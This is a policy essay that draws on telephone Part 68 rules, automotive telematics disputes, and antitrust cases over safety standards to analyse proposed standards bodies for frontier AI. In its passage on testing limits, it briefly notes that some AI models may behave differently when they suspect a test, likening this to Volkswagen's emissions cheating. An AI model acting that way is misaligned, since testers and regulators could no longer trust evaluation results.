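Under AT&T's proposal, customers could attach other firms' equipment to the network from 1 January 1969, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied and installed for a fee.

AT&T's engineers had some reason for caution. A stray tone of 2,600 hertz could cut off a call, and faulty equipment could cause the exchange to bill the wrong person. A device that screened out bad signals also meant AT&T didn't have to inspect its competitors' designs. Strassburg later testified that AT&T had gone "well beyond the requirements of Carterfone", according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, Computer Inquiry I and Deregulation 1967-1968*.

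The problem was the fee, which only competitors' customers paid, because customers who rented AT&T's own telephones did not need the device. AT&T's committee on the tariff reasoned that ordinary subscribers would otherwise have to cover the cost. The telephone companies said they charged no more than the devices cost them. Even if that was true, the fee raised their rivals' costs and not their own. Competitors soon offered protective devices they called cheaper and better, but the tariff, with a few exceptions, required the telephone company's device. Between 1969 and 1977 the device therefore met all the conditions for a moat, since customers had to have one, rivals' versions did not qualify, and AT&T controlled the supply.

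More than 10,000 protective devices of the type made for modems were in use by January 1972. Nearly a hundred types existed by 1974, and customers had 160,000 devices in total in July 1978, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*.

The evidence of harm was poor. In 1973 state regulators, who were worried about losing the equipment profits that kept home telephone rates low, published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment and concluded that this equipment had worsened telephone service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'. Counting problems with customers' equipment doesn't reveal much unless someone also counts the problems with AT&T's telephones.

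The FCC's finding also had a weakness, because most of the customers' equipment was connected through protective devices and AT&T could have credited those devices for the lack of trouble. Temin describes better evidence from before 1969. Military bases had connected their own equipment without protective devices, television networks had sent sound directly over AT&T's lines, and small independent telephone companies had joined their often primitive systems to the network, all apparently without trouble.

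### What Part 68 specified

In October 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, with 112 pages of procedures and technical specifications, which became Part 68 of its rules. *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*, a later edition of the rules, says they are meant to protect the network from harm and make telephones work with hearing aids. They set separate limits for each harm to the network.

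| Harm | What the rules limit |
|---|---|
| Electric shock to telephone workers | Voltage and leakage current |
| Interference with other people's calls | Signal power, and the electrical balance between the line's two wires |
| An exchange that mistakes an idle telephone for one in use | Electrical impedance while the telephone is hung up |
| Wrong or missing charges | Signals that could disturb billing |

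The limits are numerical, so a laboratory can check them. A typical modem, for example, could send no more than about an eighth of a milliwatt down the line, averaged over three seconds. The rules don't cover a telephone's sound quality, its usefulness or its maker's finances, so AT&T's complaints about the Carterfone on the last two points were irrelevant under them.

A manufacturer registered each model once, and customers could then plug any unit of that model into a standard jack. Customers could still connect unregistered equipment through a protective device. AT&T also had to register its own new models, because the FCC feared that if only some competitors had to register, the others could use the procedures against them.

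Judge Widener dissented when the Fourth Circuit upheld the registration programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). He noted that AT&T's equipment had been on the lines for about a hundred years, and he saw no purpose in registering it except to promote competition. He was probably right about the purpose, but if AT&T's telephones had been exempt, the company would have had little reason to keep the limits reasonable or the paperwork short.

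AT&T first estimated that the programme would cost it $350 million, a figure the FCC called unsupported. After the FCC simplified the requirements and exempted most existing equipment, AT&T put its costs at $94 million for the first year. One independent manufacturer said that redesigning its products could cost $500,000. Fixed costs like this favour large firms, but manufacturers who found the cost too high could keep using AT&T's device and be no worse off than before.

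A working replacement for the protective device came more than nine years after the Carterfone decision. The FCC began a formal inquiry only in 1972, and AT&T and the state regulators then fought the programme in court. The FCC postponed the start by a year, to June 1977. The Fourth Circuit ruled in March, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case about six months later.

### Prices and entry

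Carterfone and Part 68 opened the equipment market to any manufacturer. *The Unraveling, Part 2* credits Carterfone with making modems cheaper and easier to find, even before registration began. Customers who bought registered equipment no longer paid for a protective device.

The judges disagreed about whether removing the requirement for AT&T's protective circuit would lower the total price. The majority thought manufacturers would have to build the same protection into their products, at a similar cost. Widener replied that hardly anyone would buy a telephone and then pay AT&T for a protective circuit as well, so removing the requirement was bound to increase competition. His argument is more convincing, especially since competitors were already claiming they could make the circuits for less.

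Widener worried that home telephone bills would rise. State regulators had estimated that freer connection would cost consumers between $360 million and $740 million a year by 1980, because AT&T's profits on business equipment subsidised home service. The majority answered that the states could pay for the subsidy in other ways. Later bills don't show who was right, because the break-up of AT&T in 1984 changed telephone prices for many other reasons.

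### Cars that report to their makers

American cars have had a standard diagnostic port since the 1996 model year. Regulators wanted it for checking emissions controls, but it also lets independent mechanics use the same reader on any make of car. In 2014 carmakers agreed to offer independent repairers the tools and information they gave their own dealers, according to the Auto Care Association, a trade group for the repair industry. The agreement left out telematics, the data a car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer.

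A standard port doesn't guarantee access to what is behind it. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026), in *Closing Shop*, found that 88% of the mechanics they surveyed had turned away work in the past year because they lacked the manufacturer's software or couldn't afford it. When a repair needed such software, the mechanics spent an estimated 1.25 hours buying it, downloading it, logging in and waiting. Wiens and his co-authors campaign for repairers, so the figures may be high. Still, the carmakers kept control of the software and its price, whereas a registered telephone needed only a working line from AT&T.

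In November 2020, nearly three-quarters of Massachusetts voters approved a law on telematics, although carmakers had spent $25 million opposing it, according to Senator Warren's office (2023). The law requires cars with telematics to have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform" that gives owners and independent repairers direct access to the data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, sued within weeks. It said the necessary technology did not exist and that carmakers could not obey both the state law and federal vehicle safety law.

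The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety regulator, at first agreed with the carmakers. On 13 June 2023 it told 22 of them in a letter that federal law overrode the state's law. Ten weeks later it accepted a version of the state law. In a letter to the state, NHTSA (2023) said it was concerned about the ability "to, at scale, remotely access and send commands" that affect a car's critical safety systems. That could let an attacker who found one weakness interfere with the brakes of thousands of cars at once.

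Once NHTSA had described the harm precisely, a solution was fairly obvious. A short-range connection such as Bluetooth would give repairers the data but limit an attacker to nearby cars. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) confirmed that this was one way to comply. The state would accept any wireless technology that gave direct access to all mechanical data (Insurance Journal, 2023). NHTSA's condition was that carmakers implement the short-range approach "appropriately".

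The compromise favors carmakers over repairers. Representative Auchincloss's office (2023) objected that carmakers would keep their remote access while repairers had to stand next to the car, even though NHTSA had said that neither necessarily posed the greater cybersecurity risk. The difference matters commercially. One repairer told Wiens and colleagues that with remote data, his shop could order parts as soon as a customer's warning light came on. With a Bluetooth connection, the shop can't read the data until the car arrives.

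A federal judge dismissed the carmakers' suit in February 2025, reading the law narrowly and finding no clear conflict with federal law, according to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*. The carmakers appealed. At a hearing in February 2026, they argued that the law lets them restrict access only through a platform shared by all manufacturers, and that since no such platform exists, they could not restrict access at all. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) reports the state's reply that carmakers could switch off telematics in Massachusetts, as two had already done. One judge was "troubled" by that result. Telematics can summon help after a crash, so switching it off to comply makes cars less safe in at least one respect.

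The court suggested mediation, but the attorney general declined. The judges had not ruled by 24 August 2026 (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*). Maine has a similar law, which carmakers are also challenging. In April its governor signed changes to the law that set up a commission to oversee compliance and gave carmakers until September 2027 to provide a standard platform. A bill in Congress would have required wireless access nationally, but a House committee removed that requirement in May.

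Massachusetts voters created a right to connect, but nobody has written a technical standard for it like the FCC's 112 pages for telephones. Without one, neither carmakers nor repairers can show whether a carmaker's access controls are allowed. Massachusetts has gone six years without a standard, which is less time than the telephone case took.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let other companies' devices and services use, free of charge, the same iPhone features that its own products use. Apple may take measures to protect the integrity of its system, but it must justify each one as strictly necessary and proportionate. AT&T's tariff, by contrast, had treated every rival's device as harmful unless it connected through AT&T's own equipment.

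In March 2025 the European Commission specified how this duty applied to nine features, including showing iPhone notifications on other firms' smartwatches and pairing headphones automatically. A second decision covered how Apple should handle developers' requests. Apple challenged the first decision in the EU's General Court.

Apple objected mainly on privacy grounds. If a smartwatch displays a user's notifications, its maker may be able to read the user's messages. Apple had already warned that Meta, which had made more requests for access than anyone else, could use that access to learn a great deal about iPhone owners.

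Part of this objection could become a technical limit, since a laboratory can check that the iPhone encrypts a notification on its way to the watch and that nothing leaves the phone until the user agrees. A laboratory cannot test what Meta will do with a message after receiving it, but European privacy law already covers that. Apple would say, with some justification, that enforcement comes too late for the person whose messages have leaked, though the same is true of any app that a user trusts with messages.

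A company can also comply with a duty of equal access by giving the feature to nobody. In 2024 Apple withheld iPhone Mirroring, which lets a Mac display and control an iPhone, from European customers, citing the security risks of having to open it to others. The two carmakers that turned off telematics in Massachusetts had done much the same. Customers then lose a feature without any benefit to repairers or rival manufacturers.

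### Turning an objection into a limit

Part 68 suggests a procedure for handling an incumbent's safety objection. The incumbent must name the harm, and a regulator turns it into a measurable limit. Anyone who shows that a product stays within the limit may connect it, and the incumbent's own products must meet the same limit. NHTSA took only the first step, naming the harm in its second letter, and that was enough to move it from outright opposition to a compromise.

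The procedure works best for harms that don't adapt. A voltage that was safe in 1977 is still safe, but a connection that resisted every known attack last year may be vulnerable today. Security limits therefore need regular revision, and someone has to pay for it. Entrants also need access to an accredited laboratory and a limit that incumbents haven't written to suit their own products.

Regulators could already use this procedure for some of AI companies' safety objections. If a law made Garrick open its hospital monitoring console to Pellow's model, Garrick might object that Pellow could overload the console or see other hospitals' records. Using existing methods, a regulator could limit requests per second, set a standard format for logs, and have a tester try to reach other hospitals' records.

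Other objections are only partly ready.

| Objection | Possible limit | Can anyone measure it today? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's model would overload our monitoring system | Requests per second | Yes |
| Outside testers might leak our unreleased model | Published security requirements for the tester's computers | Mostly |
| A rival's model gives in to harmful requests | Failure rate on regularly replaced questions | For common failures |
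| A rival's model would teach a novice to make a pathogen | Improvement in a novice's performance | Slowly, with human experts |
| A rival's model might deceive the people running it | None agreed | No |

Ruling out rare failures takes many attempts. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it passes *n* attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* attempts without a failure. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 attempts, or about two days for an outside tester restricted to 10 answers a minute. Confirming a rate below one in ten million would take that tester nearly six years.

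Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of request the tester had tried, and attackers look for the ones the tester left out. A failure rate can therefore serve as a minimum requirement for connecting to a system, but a regulator would be wrong to present it as proof that the model is safe.

AI models may also behave differently during a test, unlike a telephone, which has the same impedance in a laboratory as in a kitchen. Some models speculate about whether they are being tested and may act accordingly. Volkswagen created a similar problem when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less until it was over. The fraud came to light after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to check a model's behaviour in actual use, which an outside tester can seldom do without the developer's cooperation.

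A harm that nobody can yet measure may still be real, so a temporary protective device can be a reasonable answer. Anthropic's Claude Security is a little like AT&T's device, because it stands between customers and Mythos 5. Temin thinks AT&T would have faced less hostility if it had supplied its devices free. A regulator could permit such a device only if the incumbent pays for it. The permission should also expire on a fixed date unless the incumbent produces evidence of the harm. AT&T's tariff had no such date, and the company had little reason to hurry while its rivals' customers were paying for the devices.

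## How companies have used safety standards against rivals

A measurable safety limit helps entrants only if their competitors don't control the body that writes and applies it. In the United States, private organisations write many of these limits. By 1984 more than 420 of them had issued some 32,000 standards, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. Government regulations refer to many of these standards. Competitors often sit on the committees that write them, so the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, applies to what they do there. The Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that proves it lost money through one can recover three times the loss.

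Three such disputes have reached the Supreme Court. In each, a manufacturer with a new product said its competitors had used a safety standard against it.

### The gas burner and the missing seal

The plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Co.* (1961) made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas suppliers and burner manufacturers, tested burners in its own laboratories and put a seal of approval on those that passed. It refused the seal to Radiant Burners.

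The company's complaint, Radiant Burners (1958), alleged that the tests followed no valid, objective standard and that competitors had representatives on the committee that awarded the seals. Two gas distributors also refused to supply gas for its burners, according to the Supreme Court's summary of the case, so buyers would have been unable to use them.

The U.S. District Court dismissed the suit without hearing evidence. In January 1961 the Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the allegations, if true, described an antitrust violation. The Supreme Court awarded no damages, and the company still had to prove that the tests were unfair. The parties were back before the District Court in 1962 (*Radiant Burners, Inc. v. American Gas Association*).

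### The letter about boilers

A boiler that runs short of water can explode, so heating boilers have a cutoff that stops the fuel when the water gets low. According to Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*, McDonnell & Miller had long been the leading manufacturer of these cutoffs when a small company, Hydrolevel, developed a new type. The new cutoff waited briefly before stopping the fuel.

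Customers of McDonnell & Miller and its rival Hydrolevel followed the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which at least 45 states had adopted. James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, and Hardin, a vice-president of a boiler insurer, were two of the volunteers who interpreted the relevant part of the code. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that they had planned a letter to ASME over dinner with other McDonnell & Miller officers. They wanted the letter to look like a routine enquiry and to produce an answer the company could use against Hydrolevel.

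The letter asked whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. Hardin, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, drafted the reply himself. It implied that a delay was unsafe, and ASME sent it on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device, although the code hadn't changed.

In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable because the volunteers had appeared to act with its authority. ASME, a nonprofit that sold no boiler parts, therefore faced triple damages for a scheme that benefited the employer of one of its volunteers. The ruling gives every standards body a financial reason to supervise its committees.

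### The meeting about plastic conduit

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all of it was steel. Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, had begun selling a flexible plastic version and wanted the National Electrical Code to permit it, because Carlon could not otherwise sell it in most of the country. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, revises the code every three years.

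An expert panel approved the plastic conduit in December 1979, but members could still reject the proposal at the annual meeting in May. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 new members to vote against it. Allied recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director.

*Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) quotes the Supreme Court's account of the meeting. Group leaders with walkie-talkies and hand signals told the recruits where to sit and how to vote. Few recruits had the documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The proposal lost 394 to 390. Without the recruits' votes, it would have passed 390 to 164.

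Carlon sued, and Allied argued that it had been lobbying. American antitrust law allows companies to jointly ask the government for a law that hurts their competitors. At oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 with amendments, so influencing the code was a way of influencing legislation. The Court ruled against Allied, seven to two, holding that a company with a financial interest does not have this protection when it votes on a standard in a private association.

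Allied may have been right about the danger. Its lawyer told the justices that both lower courts had found scientific evidence that the plastic was hazardous in a fire, and Justice Scalia said the jury had found that the steel companies believed this. NFPA allowed the product in 1984, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. Carlon's lawyer conceded that the steel companies could lawfully have published a joint pamphlet of accurate safety data, even to protect their sales. The jury objected to how the companies had won the vote, and found that Allied had "subverted" NFPA's process even though Allied had broken none of the association's rules.

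The jury set Carlon's losses at $3.8 million, or $11.4 million after tripling. The award covered only sales Carlon lost because private buyers and inspectors followed the code. Carlon did not claim losses in places where the code was law, so the damages may have left out much of the harm.

### What better procedures would have changed

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits more than 200 American standards bodies. Its *Essential Requirements* set rules for how these bodies reach decisions. The 2025 edition still applied, unchanged, when ANSI (2026) reminded the bodies in February to certify that they comply. The main safeguards in the requirements would have affected the three cases quite differently.

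| Safeguard | Radiant Burners | Hydrolevel | Allied Tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced membership | Competitors could not have dominated the committee | Little effect, since one man drafted the reply | Little effect on its own |
| Open participation | The company could have taken part in writing the tests | Hydrolevel could have attended, had there been a meeting | Already present, and the steel companies exploited it |
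| Public comment | Engineers could have criticised vague tests | Hydrolevel could have objected before the reply went out | Little effect, since the recruits ignored the technical debate |
| Written answers to objections | The association would have had to defend its tests | The subcommittee would have had to explain why a delay was unsafe | The steel companies would have had to put their fire-safety case in writing |
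| Appeals | People outside the committee could have reviewed the refusal | A wrong reply might not have lasted as long | Carlon appealed twice and lost |

ANSI's rules deal mainly with how a body writes and approves a standard. The gas association was accused of misusing an existing standard when it tested a product, and ASME was accused of doing so when it answered a letter. These rules would have helped only if the two bodies had also applied them to test results and interpretations. Even then, the gas association's procedures could not have made a distributor supply gas.

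A balance requirement probably wouldn't have prevented the packed meeting. ANSI's traditional test for balance on a safety standard is that no single interest, such as producers or users, makes up more than a third of the voting body. The steel industry's recruits were 230 of the 784 voters, or 29%. Counting all producers together might have pushed the total over a third, but the recruits also included sales agents and relatives, who are hard to classify. A rule of one vote per company would have dealt with Allied's 155 recruits much more directly.

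David Balto, then an official at the Federal Trade Commission, suggested two further safeguards in a speech on standards and antitrust law. The first is to bar the members most affected by an innovation from deciding on it. That would have disqualified James, who worked for McDonnell & Miller, but probably not Hardin, who worked for an insurer and drafted the reply. Such a rule can also exclude the people who know the subject best. The second is to specify what a product must achieve and leave the design open. If the electrical code had accepted any conduit that passed a given fire test, the steel companies would have had no vote to pack until someone proposed changing the test.

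Balto also explained that judges focus on procedure because they can tell whether a meeting was fair far more easily than whether plastic conduit is safe enough. But this protection is incomplete, because a committee can follow every rule and still choose a standard that suits its largest members.

American law encourages balance in standards bodies but doesn't impose quotas. Under a 2004 statute, a court must weigh the good and bad effects of a standards body's conduct before condemning it, if the body is open and balanced and hears appeals. The limits of this protection came up in a lawsuit that NSS Labs, which sells tests of security software, filed in 2018 against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and several of its members. It alleged that they had agreed on a standard that put some testers at a disadvantage and had then refused to deal with testers that didn't follow it.

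The US Department of Justice argued in 2019 that the organisation might not qualify for the statute's protection. According to NSS Labs, most of the organisation's members sold security products and only a few tested them. AI developers would face the same legal risk if they agreed among themselves how outsiders must test their models.

Training standards for professionals can also exclude competitors. ANSI (2026) describes an appeal over the training of forensic document examiners, the experts who decide whether a signature is genuine. For 20 years, the guidance had let trainees spread the equivalent of two years' full-time training over up to four years. The appellant complained that a new standard had removed this flexibility, and blamed an unbalanced committee. A similar rule for AI auditors could determine how many people qualify.

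### Who may vote, read and implement

The safeguards above concern who has a say in a standard. Even with a vote on a standard for medical AI models, Pellow might have to pay to read the final text or need a competitor's permission to follow it.

The EU's courts have made standards easier to access. A product that meets one of the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding law, so manufacturers have a strong reason to follow them. Two nonprofit organisations asked the European Commission for copies of four such standards, most of them about toys, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC stress in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that they keep their copyright. A manufacturer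 may therefore be able to read a standard for free without having the right to republish it.

A second ruling, in April 2026, extended the principle to international standards. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to enforce emission limits for filter cigarettes. An EU directive sets the limits, but the methods for measuring emissions are in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IBF Solutions reports that the court required individuals to be given free access to the standards.

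*Is it really all about the money* (Kanevskaia) points out that standards bodies depend on selling standards to pay for writing them. If free access ended those sales and the bodies raised membership fees to compensate, small companies could read every standard but might no longer be able to afford the membership they need to vote. After the first ruling, SBS (2024), which represents small businesses in standards work, warned that the ruling must not reduce their participation. Public funding would avoid this problem. *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) says the second ruling makes the EU responsible for the costs.

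The third kind of openness, the freedom to implement a standard, often depends on patents. Many standards bodies ask their members to disclose any patent that a draft standard would require, and to promise to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Suppose a patented circuit saves manufacturers $1 per device over the next-best design. Before a committee chooses a design, the patent's owner can charge at most $1 per device. Once every factory uses the circuit, switching might cost $10 per device, and the owner could charge almost that much. A FRAND promise is meant to keep the price close to $1 and make the licence available to competitors. The promise seldom includes a figure, so courts may have to decide what is reasonable.

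The system also fails if a patent owner never makes the promise. Rambus, a designer of memory-chip technology, belonged to the memory industry's standards body in the early 1990s. It didn't tell the other members that it was seeking patents on features they were considering. After manufacturers adopted the standards, Rambus demanded royalties. The Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2006 that Rambus had unlawfully gained a monopoly by deceiving the standards body.

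An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008 because the Commission had not shown that the standards body would have chosen a different technology if it had known. The court reasoned that if the body would have chosen the same technology but obtained a FRAND promise first, the deception had raised prices but had not unlawfully excluded competitors. By then, according to Contreras, the Rambus litigation had led standards bodies around the world to re-examine their patent policies.

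Those policies are also subject to a vote. In 2015 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose standards include Wi-Fi, changed its patent rules. Companies that earn much of their income from licences objected that the committee that drafted the changes did not represent them properly. A safety standard for AI could be hard to implement even if no patents covered it. If it required developers to grade answers with a judge model that only Garrick sells, Pellow would need Garrick's cooperation, just as a chip manufacturer needs a licence from a patent holder.

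### Slow procedures and empty seats

Open procedures take time. Carlon first proposed its conduit in 1978 and got it into the code six years later. Balto warned that a high-technology standard that needs everyone's agreement may be obsolete before anyone uses it, and AI models change much faster than electrical wiring. But Hardin's reply about boilers was the quickest decision in the three cases because he didn't consult the rest of the subcommittee.

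The evidence on attendance mostly supports the critics. Robert Hamilton, a law professor, studied ASTM, a large American standards body that bars producers from having more votes than everyone else combined. Its voting committees followed that rule, but smaller working groups, made up largely of people from industry, did much of the detailed drafting. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission raised the same problem in 1983. In 2019, Contreras and three co-authors reported that 89% of the participants they surveyed wanted standards bodies to balance different interests when making major policy changes. Some bodies still struggled to persuade consumer groups to spend time on the work.

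Low attendance also makes it cheap to pack a meeting. Only about 2.5% of NFPA's 31,500 members voted on plastic conduit. The steel companies spent just over $100,000 on their 230 recruits, or roughly $435 per vote. Pellow could afford that too, but Garrick could outspend it.

Pellow would benefit from rights it can use without travelling, such as reading the working group's drafts and sending written objections that the committee has to answer. Closing the meeting would not help Pellow, because the large companies would still attend. Public money could pay for hospitals and patients' groups to attend.

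NFPA can amend its code between regular revisions for urgent matters, though it rejected Carlon's request for such an amendment. An AI standards body could publish a temporary test within weeks and let it lapse after a year unless a full vote confirmed it. The standards bodies forming around frontier AI could write this time limit into their rules before any member has a product that depends on keeping a temporary test in place.

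## The standards bodies forming around frontier AI

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the American boiler code, which manufacturers have to follow. Several organisations hope to write parts of one. They differ in who takes part and in whether anyone has to follow their standards.

| Body | Who takes part | Who pays | What it may decide | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Its members | Shared advice on safety practice | Nobody |
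| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government staff | Taxpayers | How to test the models it receives | Developers that sign voluntary agreements |
| Joint Technical Committee 21 | Experts sent by European standards bodies | Mostly the experts' employers | Technical standards for the EU's AI Act | Nobody directly, but following them is the easiest way to obey the law |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, others undecided | Not announced | Rules on testing, incident reports and auditors | Not announced |

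### The bodies already at work

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. No hospital, insurer or patients' group has a vote, so the forum would fail ANSI's one-third test for balance. This imbalance hardly matters while the forum only publishes advice, which Pellow can ignore, but it would matter a good deal if a court began to treat that advice as the measure of reasonable care.

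CAISI is the US Commerce Department's testing office. Developers have no vote there, so a competitor can't pack its meetings with supporters. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and notes that CAISI can't legally require anyone to submit a model. The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that a developer may still find it hard to refuse.

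Government testing does worse on openness and appeals. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the United States has also had a classified benchmarking process since June. Pellow can't comment on a test it isn't allowed to read, and it might never learn why if it failed. Tests of dangerous abilities need some secrecy, but an independent official with a security clearance could still hear an appeal.

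In Europe, CEN and CENELEC run the joint committee that is writing standards for the AI Act. National standards bodies send experts and vote on the results. Developers don't do all the drafting. James Gealy of the nonprofit SaferAI, for example, co-edits the risk management standard, according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). The national votes and a public comment stage give this committee the fairest formal procedure of the four. It is also slow, and its late standards were one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The standards mainly concern those systems, which include some medical software, so they may affect Pellow before they affect a frontier laboratory.

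The Linux Foundation, which hosts jointly maintained open-source software, has a different aim for its Appia Foundation, launched in June 2026. Appia's specifications are meant to let companies reuse safety evidence along the AI supply chain. Suppose that assembling the evidence for one model costs $400,000, and that fifty companies build products on that model. If each has to start again, they spend $20 million between them. If each can rely on the developer's file and spend $60,000 testing only its own changes, the total is $3.4 million, and an entrant's bill falls by 85%. (All these figures are invented.)

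The saving depends on a hospital accepting the original developer's evidence, and on that evidence still holding after the model is changed. It may not hold, because further training sometimes weakens a model's safeguards. The original developer must also hand over the file. If Garrick is allowed to refuse, or to charge Pellow $340,000 for it, the shared format saves Pellow nothing.

### Three chief executives and three regulators

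In June and July 2026, the heads of the three leading American laboratories each published a plan for testing frontier models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the plans by the older institution each is based on.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day. Sam Altman prefers a forum led by the United States, equivalent to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

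The most worrying detail for a competitor is that Altman's plan would use access to frontier models and markets to make others comply. Frontier developers control access to their models, so a company that lost its certificate could also lose its supplier, which might be a rival. Amodei's agency could do more damage with a single decision, but it would be a public authority that a developer could challenge in court.

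OpenAI has also backed a more conventional approach. Its June blueprint would strengthen CAISI and incorporate the state laws into a federal law that overrides state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### What Hassabis proposed

Most of the later planning started from Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a new standards body. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would give the body access to these models for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

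The body would test whether models help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would also test for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Industry would supply most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis wanted the body in place within months, ideally "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

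Unlike the thresholds in the state laws, this one depends on what a model can do, not on its developer's revenue. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and gives those of start-ups and universities as examples. A start-up that reached the frontier would have the same duties as Google, as would a foreign company with an open-weight frontier model.

The exemption could even hurt Pellow. Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry prestige, and only a developer with a sufficiently capable model can earn it. A hospital's purchasing department might come to see the title as a sign of safety. Pellow's modest model could be safer than any frontier model and still not qualify for the review. The body could avoid this by testing any model at its developer's request for a posted fee.

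Helping to develop the first tests could also give a laboratory an advantage. Hassabis says the body would develop them in consultation with the frontier laboratories and only later build private tests of its own. The laboratories that helped would know the early tests long before a newcomer saw them, and could prepare for them or argue for ones their models already pass.

The order in which the body tests models also matters. Suppose it can test two models at once, each test takes 30 days, and five developers submit models in the same week. The first two get their results after a month and the fifth after three. Open-weight models are only months behind in hacking skills, so a three-month wait is a serious setback, and whoever decides the order can hurt a rival without failing its model. A published rule, such as first come, first served, would remove most of that power.

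The proposal also had support outside the frontier laboratories. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did the heads of the payments company Block and the storage company Box, according to Fortune (2026). Companies like Block and Box buy AI models, and would be among the first to pay more if the body turned into a cartel. But these executives praised the proposal on social media in its first week, when there were few details to consider.

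### How the federal version stalled

The Trump administration was already considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, who said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, the new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street firms and AI companies would jointly set the safety standards. The regulator's funding and the SEC's exact role were unclear.

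Including banks would have added some balance, because they buy AI models and suffer when someone uses one to attack them. The developers would have had to persuade people who don't sell models. But this would not have helped every AI buyer, since banks care about cyberattacks and have no particular reason to care about drug doses.

In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still suggested that industry and government could soon agree on such a body. They did not agree, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Gold (2026) noted in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

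The fullest public account, 李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarises reporting by The Information that relied on unnamed sources. In this account, public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stopped the order. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. If that is right, the three companies had asked for a supervised body and failed to get one, so they did not simply choose to escape supervision.

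### The September plan

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Almost everything else known about the plan comes from anonymous sources. Some of them said the talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

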